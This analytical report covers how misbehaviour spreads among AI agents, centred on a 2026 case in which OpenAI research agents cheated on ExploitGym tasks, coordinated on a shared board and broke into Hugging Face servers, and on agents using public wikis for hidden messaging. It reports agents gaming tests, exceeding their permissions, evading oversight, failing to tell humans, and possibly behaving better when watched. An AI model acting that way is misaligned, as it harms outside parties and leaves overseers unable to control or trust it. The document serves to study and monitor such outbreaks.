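By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The first note came 60 days before the break-in, the team's observation about 46 days before, and the alert 14 days before. No one seems to have connected these signals. In June, responders knew about the board but saw no need to stop the test. In July, other responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

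Agents had a new board less than three days after the messages were wiped. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the earlier board was in use, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication between agents. Wiping the messages did not remove the model's tendency to write them.

OpenAI had no further warning before the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did.

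### Transmission, common cause or inflow?

The agents had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages. About 95% of those in the attack ran the same research model, and most of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of all tested agents that ran the research model is not public, so the 95% figure doesn't show that this model was more susceptible.

Many agents also had the same reason to cheat. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents given more time to reason were also more likely to use the board, which fits the earlier point that longer runs create more contacts.

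Agents repeatedly had the same ideas independently. The agent that started the main board did not know that other agents had set up a board earlier that day. In May, agents in unrelated runs had already gone to Hugging Face to look for missing files.

Other habits did pass from agent to agent. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. About eight hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within minutes another agent inspected it and copied the idea. An investigator with only the dates would probably have concluded that each mailbox was copied from an earlier one, but the agents' recorded reasoning suggests that at least two agents invented the idea independently.

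One agent acted as a hub. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through other agents.

Inflow explains part of the growth, since many more agents joined the board when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Separating inflow from transmission would require knowing how many agents were running each hour, but OpenAI withheld the exact figures. The attack became widespread among agents on the board, but if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents in the test ever used the board.

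### Can anyone estimate R?

The published counts are compatible with almost any value of R. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours 76 had. Two opposite explanations fit these numbers equally well:

- **No transmission:** Agents with impossible tasks were already searching the shared service, and each would have found the board sooner or later. If about a quarter of the remaining searchers found it each hour, 53 would have done so after three hours and 76 after six, out of an eventual 94. R would be zero.
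- **Only transmission:** One agent started the board, and every agent on it drew in others. The logistic curve that described Code Red fits the counts if each agent drew in 1.7 others an hour at first and only about 76 agents were susceptible. If agents stayed on the board for a day, R would be about 41.

The cluster-size formula can't decide between them, because it gives an R close to 1 for any single large cluster, however the cluster arose.

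It is also unclear which agent affected which, because the agents all read the same board. An agent that joined the attack might have read messages from dozens of others first. Wijk and colleagues matched many messages with their readers, and an AI model rated how much each message changed what its reader did. An analyst could use these links to estimate how many agents each participant influenced. The estimates would be rough, because AI agents did most of the analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

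Even with perfect links, the records would lack a comparison group, because they cover only agents that used the board. They can't show how many agents with impossible tasks would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model, so that comparison is now hard to run.

### From 20% to over 90% in a few hours

By early morning on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the effort against Hugging Face. At about 04:40, one of them found a way to read data from the company's servers, and another soon confirmed it and posted the method. Participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00, and the largest number of agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

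The sudden change was in how useful the attack appeared, not in how the agents were connected. Every agent could already read the board, so a message needed to persuade only one reader in 533 for its R to reach 1. A map of who could read whose messages would have looked much the same on 10 July as on 11 July. General statistical warning signs depend on a gradual slowing, which a sudden discovery leaves no time for.

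The agents' reasons for joining suggest that shared motives mattered more than loyalty to the group. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as seeking access to the scoring system or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled 25 as following an assignment or dividing up work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

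The example of others still influenced some agents. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If many agents thought this way, each new participant would have made the next more likely to join, as in a complex contagion. Researchers could test this by showing some agents only the discovery and others both the discovery and messages from agents that had already joined. The Tencent tests of inherited work don't measure this effect, because each agent saw only one unsafe history.

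Someone watching the board would have had one to four hours to respond after the discovery, starting at 21:40 on a Friday in California. Anyone following the main board since it started late on 8 July would have had more than two days.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigation classed as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. The attack declined because these agents stopped running, not because agents abandoned it or corrected themselves, so a falling number of participants would have been poor evidence that R had dropped below 1.

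The board also continued to influence agents after most of its users had gone. A later group of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted some of its practices. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left on the shared service.

### DseWiki: a signal in public view

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September 2026) that agents had turned it into a message board. Researchers from the AI safety group Nightingale had found the activity in late August. The agents appear to have been answering research questions, and they used the wiki to share ways to cheat.

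Reports differ on how much the agents posted:

| Source | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Seetharaman and Satter | More than 15,000 edits | Began in May |
| Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) | 18,000 messages under 3,700 names | Six weeks |
| ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* | About 18,000 posts, with nearly 17,000 edits identified as agents' work | This spring |
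| Fortune (2026) | – | Roughly two months |

The totals may differ because some sources count posts and others count edits, and because researchers could not attribute every edit to an agent. The 3,700 names could also overstate the number of agents, since agents chose their own names and one agent could use several. Counting internet addresses similarly overstated the number of machines infected by Code Red.

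The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, or two a year. The agents made between 250 and 430 a day, depending on the count. An alarm for unusual edit rates would have detected them at almost any threshold, and anyone could have viewed the pages.

The site's moderator noticed and began deleting pages in June. On 19 June an agent warned others that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and named a backup page to use if the current one vanished. Deleting pages was therefore too slow to end the exchange. The same problem arises when affected agents write a failure into new files while someone cleans the old ones.

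Researchers discovered the activity about three months after it began. The moderator could see the surge but may not have known what it was, although about half of the users had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. OpenAI was better placed to trace it, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials learned of it only weeks before the September report. The company said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

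Once people knew what to look for, they found similar cases quickly. Within hours of the report, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, noted hints of other affected wikis. Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, described findings from six investigators or groups. Everyone they spoke to agreed that agents had used more than ten additional sites. One researcher counted 18 and Nightingale counted 23, and both said there were probably more. A researcher also told Fortune (2026) that the activity had begun before the period first reported and continued after it.

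Investigators linked many of the sites through identical strings of text or similar usernames. These matches can't show that agents on one site recruited those on another, because agents working on the same obscure questions could have left the same text in several places.

### Cases that stayed contained

Nearly all the agents mapped on Moltbook, the social network for agents, belonged to one connected group. But Papadopoulos and colleagues searched archived posts and concluded that probably no idea had spread over several hops, so an alarm based on connections alone would probably have been false. The archived posts are incomplete evidence, though, because they don't include what agents saved in private memory or passed on elsewhere.

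Comparing Moltbook with the Hugging Face incident suggests that agents need a reason to adopt what they read. Ideas on Moltbook appeared in a crowded feed of unrelated posts, whereas many agents on the ExploitGym board had impossible tasks and were looking for the kind of help that others offered. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the content also differed.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported prompt injections that replicated themselves in simulated tools. They stayed contained, but that is weak evidence about their reproduction number (R) elsewhere. A simulated inbox has no real recipients, so the number of contacts depends on how the testers built the simulation.

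### Which signals were clear only in hindsight?

The table separates what people could have recognised at the time from what they learned later.

| Case and signal | Who could see it | Recognisable beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: message boards from May | OpenAI | Yes as misconduct, but not as a sign of this attack |
| Hugging Face: June alert and July outage | OpenAI's responders | Yes, and they traced both to agents |
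| Hugging Face: many impossible tasks | OpenAI and readers of the ExploitGym paper | Yes, but the strong link to the board emerged later |
| Hugging Face: worsening behaviour in training | OpenAI, from its training records | Possibly, but OpenAI measured it only afterwards |
| Hugging Face: rapid growth of the new board | OpenAI, if it had monitored the board | Yes, just over two days before the break-in |
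| DseWiki: surge in edits | Anyone who visited the site | The surge was obvious, but its source was less so |
| Moltbook: dense connections | Anyone who mapped the network | Yes, but no known outbreak followed |
| Simulated tools: self-copying injections | The testers | Yes, as evidence of adoption but not of real contacts |

Counting every incident equally would have hidden a warning in one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI later reviewed the run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

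Looking back from the attack makes the boards seem like a better predictor than they were. If the main ExploitGym board, DseWiki and the 18 to 23 other sites each count as one board, only 4–5% led to an attack of that severity. The true figure is uncertain because investigators have probably missed some boards, and because boards used by the same agents are not independent.

A 5% chance of a serious attack could still justify a response, particularly if the response is pausing an internal test. The boards also deserved attention for their own sake, because agents that were supposed to work separately were helping each other cheat.

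OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time to stop the test if someone had acted on the alert. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning how this attack unfolded, and its report gives no false alarm rate, so this result is weak evidence that the system would catch a different attack.

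## Which measurements could give usable warning?

The most useful warning would probably come from combining a test of how readily agents adopt a failure with a log of which failures came from earlier ones. The test can reveal a danger before a developer releases a model, and the log can show the reproduction number, R, approaching 1. Neither has been publicly shown to predict outbreaks among deployed agents, and either one alone would probably give mostly false alarms.

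### Six candidate indicators

The first table shows how to calculate each indicator and who has the data. The first two indicators are dynamic, meaning they track spread already under way, and the other four are structural.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Who has the data | Tested on AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R from linked incidents | Cases that came from another case ÷ all cases | Operators that log what agents read | Measured in simulations; borrowed from epidemiology as a warning |
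| Growth of the largest clusters | Compare the largest cluster in successive batches of equal size | The same operators | Borrowed from epidemiology |
| Degree variance | Map each agent's contacts, then calculate (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ | Operators and platforms that host agents | Simulations show that hubs matter; the formula is borrowed |
| Adoption probability | Share of exposed agents that take up a test failure | Developers, operators and outside testers | Yes, in laboratories |
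| Memory survival | Plant harmless entries and count how many remain after each session | Operators | Yes, but only over a few sessions |
| Model concentration | Share of contacts between agents that run the same model | Operators, for their own agents | Partly: researchers have measured shared errors, but not outbreaks |

The second table shows when each indicator should cause concern. T is the chance that a failure crosses a given link before it is corrected. The lead times are rough estimates from theory and from the records of diseases, computer worms and financial crises.

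| Indicator | Warning value | Likely lead time | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R from linked incidents | Upper confidence limit reaches 1 | Months if R rises slowly, none if it jumps | A faulty update that looks like one large cluster |
| Growth of the largest clusters | No fixed value | Months if R rises slowly, none if it jumps | One unusually active agent |
| Degree variance | The calculated value exceeds 1/T | Months | Contacts that rarely influence anyone |
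| Adoption probability | 1 ÷ number of unaffected agents reached before correction | Weeks, if testing ends before release | Test wording more persuasive than real failures |
| Memory survival | 1 ÷ (contacts per day × adoption probability), in days | Weeks to months | Entries that the system never retrieves |
| Model concentration | Depends on how easily failures cross between models | Months | Shared flaws that ordinary tasks never trigger |

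If an affected agent reaches eight unaffected agents before correction, R (the average number of agents it passes the failure to) exceeds 1 when the adoption probability is above 12.5%. If faster correction cuts the number reached to four, the limit rises to 25%. The safe adoption rate therefore differs between systems, and an operator that doesn't log contacts can't tell what its own limit is.

Developers publish few tests that would help. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two examples in the documents that accompany new models: some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation in which agents compete. Operators would usually have to measure adoption themselves.

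### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 2% of quarters precede an outbreak, and an indicator has 90% sensitivity (it gives an alarm in 90% of those quarters) and 90% specificity (it gives no alarm in 90% of the others). The table shows the expected results over 1,000 quarters.

| | Outbreak follows | No outbreak follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |

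Only 18 of the 116 alarms are true, but the indicator is still informative. An alarm raises the chance of an outbreak from 2% to about 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.2%.

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of true alarms to only 17%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because at 98% specificity about half of all alarms would be true.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the operator checks. With quarterly checks, this indicator gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. With daily checks and the same specificity, it would give about 36 a year. Watching more indicators also adds false alarms. If six indicators each had 90% specificity and their errors were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 47% of quiet quarters.

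An operator would struggle to verify these percentages from its own history. If 2% of quarters precede an outbreak, it would need about 125 years to observe ten outbreaks. Operators would need to pool their records or plant test failures in copies of their systems.

### What a second indicator adds

Suppose a structural and a dynamic indicator each have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the operator acts only when both give an alarm. The accuracy of the combined alarm depends on how strongly the two indicators' errors are correlated, as it does when two AI models check the same work.

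| Rule | Outbreaks detected | False alarms per 1,000 quarters | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 98 | 16% |
| Both, correlation 0 | 81% | 10 | 62% |
| Both, correlation 0.2 | 83% | 27 | 38% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 86% | 54 | 24% |
| Both, correlation 1 | 90% | 98 | 16% |

If the two indicators err independently, requiring both to signal before raising an alarm increases the share of alarms that are true from 16% to 62%, but the operator misses almost twice as many outbreaks. If the indicators always err together, the second adds nothing.

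R and the size of the largest clusters would be a poor pair of indicators, because both come from the same incident records. A faulty update that makes 500 agents fail at once would distort both. Adoption tests and R come from different data, but both could still be wrong at the same time if one AI model decides what counts as a failure in each. Anderson recommends that monitors run different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families.

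Requiring both alarms makes a warning more reliable, but the operator must wait for the slower one. A structural alarm alone could therefore justify easy preparations, such as agreeing which connections to cut, while the operator waits for dynamic evidence before doing anything disruptive.

### What the Australian framework would measure

Most of these indicators need data that only operators have. The Australian government's framework for multi-agent systems, which Reid and colleagues wrote and the government published on 10 August 2026, suggests ways to collect it. The framework offers a range of options and doesn't commit the government to any of them. Several would supply the data in the tables above:

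- **Links between events:** Organisations would log each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, with a separate identifier for every running copy. They could also tag each piece of data with its origin and keep the tag as the data passes between agents. An analyst could use these records to estimate R.
- **Responses to planted faults:** Testers would insert corrupted results or malformed messages where agents exchange work, then measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.
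- **Reviewers' performance:** Organisations would track how many approvals each reviewer handles per hour, how long requests wait, and how many planted errors reviewers catch.

Reviewers' performance could itself be a leading indicator. In the earlier example with checks every eight hours, reviewers who caught 80% of failures corrected them after an average of six hours. If a heavier workload cut their catch rate to 50%, the average would double to 12 hours, and R would double too.

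Reid and colleagues describe a case that shows why origin tags matter. In mid-2025, AI agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event. One of them, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file named as if it contained the list, and other agents treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An origin tag would have shown that an agent had created the file without a source. The agents ran models from different companies, so low model concentration would have been falsely reassuring.

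Records are harder to combine when agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations share incident reports and pool data to detect patterns that none could see alone. On the open internet, no organisation has the necessary overview, and the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents doesn't yet exist.

Shared agent identifiers would help, but they wouldn't cover every agent. Commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents, while self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An analyst who treated every account as independent could badly overestimate how many separate sources support a claim.

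Even with a complete log, analysts can miss an attack if they examine each agent separately. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for several Claude agents. As Anderson explains, Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the combined attack.

### What incident reports record

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Counsel Stack's copy of the law lists four required items:

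- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short description
- whether it involved internal use of a model

None of the items covers which earlier case led to the incident. A developer could explain the link in the description, or may amend its report if it discovers a link later, but the law doesn't require either.

Many contained failures will probably never be reported to the state, because the law targets catastrophic risks. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes these as risks that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Reports are also exempt from public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's summaries begin in 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so outside researchers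 will probably be unable to link the cases.

The 15-day reporting deadline is also too long for some outbreaks. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on 20 July 2026. If the break-in counted as a critical safety incident, the report was due on 4 August, 24 days after the attack.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default interval is three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This schedule would suit structural indicators, which usually change slowly, but developers decide what to assess.

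In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. But in July 2026, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

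The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little practical effect yet because the delayed sections define which systems are high-risk. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

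Providers of some high-risk systems will also report directly to the AI Office, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes. That could make it easier to connect cases from different countries. But the reports will help estimate R only if they identify the earlier case, message or file that led to each incident.

Public databases are even less suitable for early warning. Reid and colleagues point out that the main ones record harms only after they become public, so they miss many failures that organisations find internally. The missing failures include the small clusters that are most important for estimating R.

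### Decoy agents

A decoy agent is an agent, or an address that looks like one, that no legitimate task requires contacting. Any message to it is therefore suspicious. The idea comes from network telescopes, which are used to detect worms.

Suppose 1% of the addresses available to agents are decoys, and affected agents choose addresses at random. One agent that makes 20 contacts has an 18% chance of reaching a decoy. Ten such agents have an 87% chance of reaching at least one, so the operator would probably get an alarm while the failure was still small.

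Agents rarely choose contacts at random, so where decoys are placed matters more than how many there are. OpenAI's agents found one another through a shared software service. A decoy there might have attracted some of them, but one in a company-wide directory might not have.

Decoys could also show how a failure spreads. An operator could put a different decoy address in each team's shared notes. If an agent in the sales team then contacts the address from the engineering team's notes, information has probably passed between the teams. This doesn't prove that anything harmful has spread, because the agent may have been looking for help with a legitimate task. Security software that checks every address would also cause false alarms, and an affected agent might recognise a decoy and avoid it.

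### Would the measurements stay reliable?

**A new model can make old measurements obsolete** because adoption and memory survival can change with each release. If an agent reaches eight others, an increase in the share that adopt the failure from 10% to 15% raises R from 0.8 to 1.2, past the fixed threshold of 1. Operators therefore need to repeat these tests before switching models.

Dynamic indicators may take too long to estimate. An operator that sees ten clusters a week needs ten weeks to collect 100, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.08 at an R of 0.8 under favourable conditions. A new model could arrive before the estimate is ready.

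The agents' surroundings also change. Among software tools that agents can connect to, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to research cited by Reid and colleagues. They recommend updating test environments regularly and comparing each agent with its own past behaviour.

**Agents may behave differently when they suspect a test.** If each affected agent reaches eight others, and 5% of those adopt the failure in tests but 15% do in ordinary work, an operator will estimate R at 0.4 when it is actually 1.2. If agents behave better when observed, operators would therefore miss outbreaks rather than raise false alarms.

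Reid and colleagues suggest giving an agent the same task several times while changing only what it is told about monitoring. They call these "honeypot evaluations", although the tests don't involve decoy agents. If the behaviour changes, the operator knows that ordinary test results are unreliable. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that those results are reliable, because the agent may not have believed what it was told.

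Logs of ordinary work reduce this problem but don't remove it, since agents can communicate through channels that the log doesn't cover.

**People and models can learn to improve a measure without reducing the danger.** If 60 of a company's 100 cases came from earlier cases, R is about 0.6. The company could report 0.3 by recording half of those 60 as original. An auditor could check for this by planting harmless failures with known links and counting how many appear in the company's records.

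Training can have a similar effect on models. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour earns a high reward, adding an AI monitor may teach models to hide it better. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training. They also advise hiding the exact conditions that trigger automatic limits on shared resources, so that agents can't learn to stay just short of triggering the limits. But hiding the conditions also makes them harder for outsiders to check.

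### What an alarm could trigger

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and how much the response would disrupt.

| Response | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a sample of recent failures | Tests whether the alarm is real | Staff time |
| Check agents more often | Shortens the time to correction | More reviewers or slower work |
| Stop agents writing to shared files and memory | Prevents new contamination | Agents can't save useful results |
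| Delay a new model | Prevents a sudden change in adoption | Users wait for improvements |
| Restore an earlier saved state | Removes recent contamination | Work since then is lost |
| Disconnect hubs or pause all agents | Cuts contacts immediately | Dependent work stops |

Suppose an outbreak would cost a company $1 million, and a response would prevent half of that loss. If the alarm has a 16% chance of being true, the response is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $80,000. If two independent indicators agree, raising the chance to 62%, the limit rises to about $310,000. Tracing a few failures would usually be worthwhile after any alarm, but pausing every agent would often require stronger evidence.

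For failures that spread within minutes, operators would need to automate at least the first response. Reid and colleagues suggest limits that tighten in stages, from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system. They also warn that stopping a coordinating agent may leave the agents it started still running, so the shutdown command has to reach those agents too.

Stopping a failure that spreads across companies is harder. Reid and colleagues found no established forum where operators could coordinate a shutdown across platforms, and they say it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it interrupted other companies' services. A company might therefore hesitate to act on a good warning.
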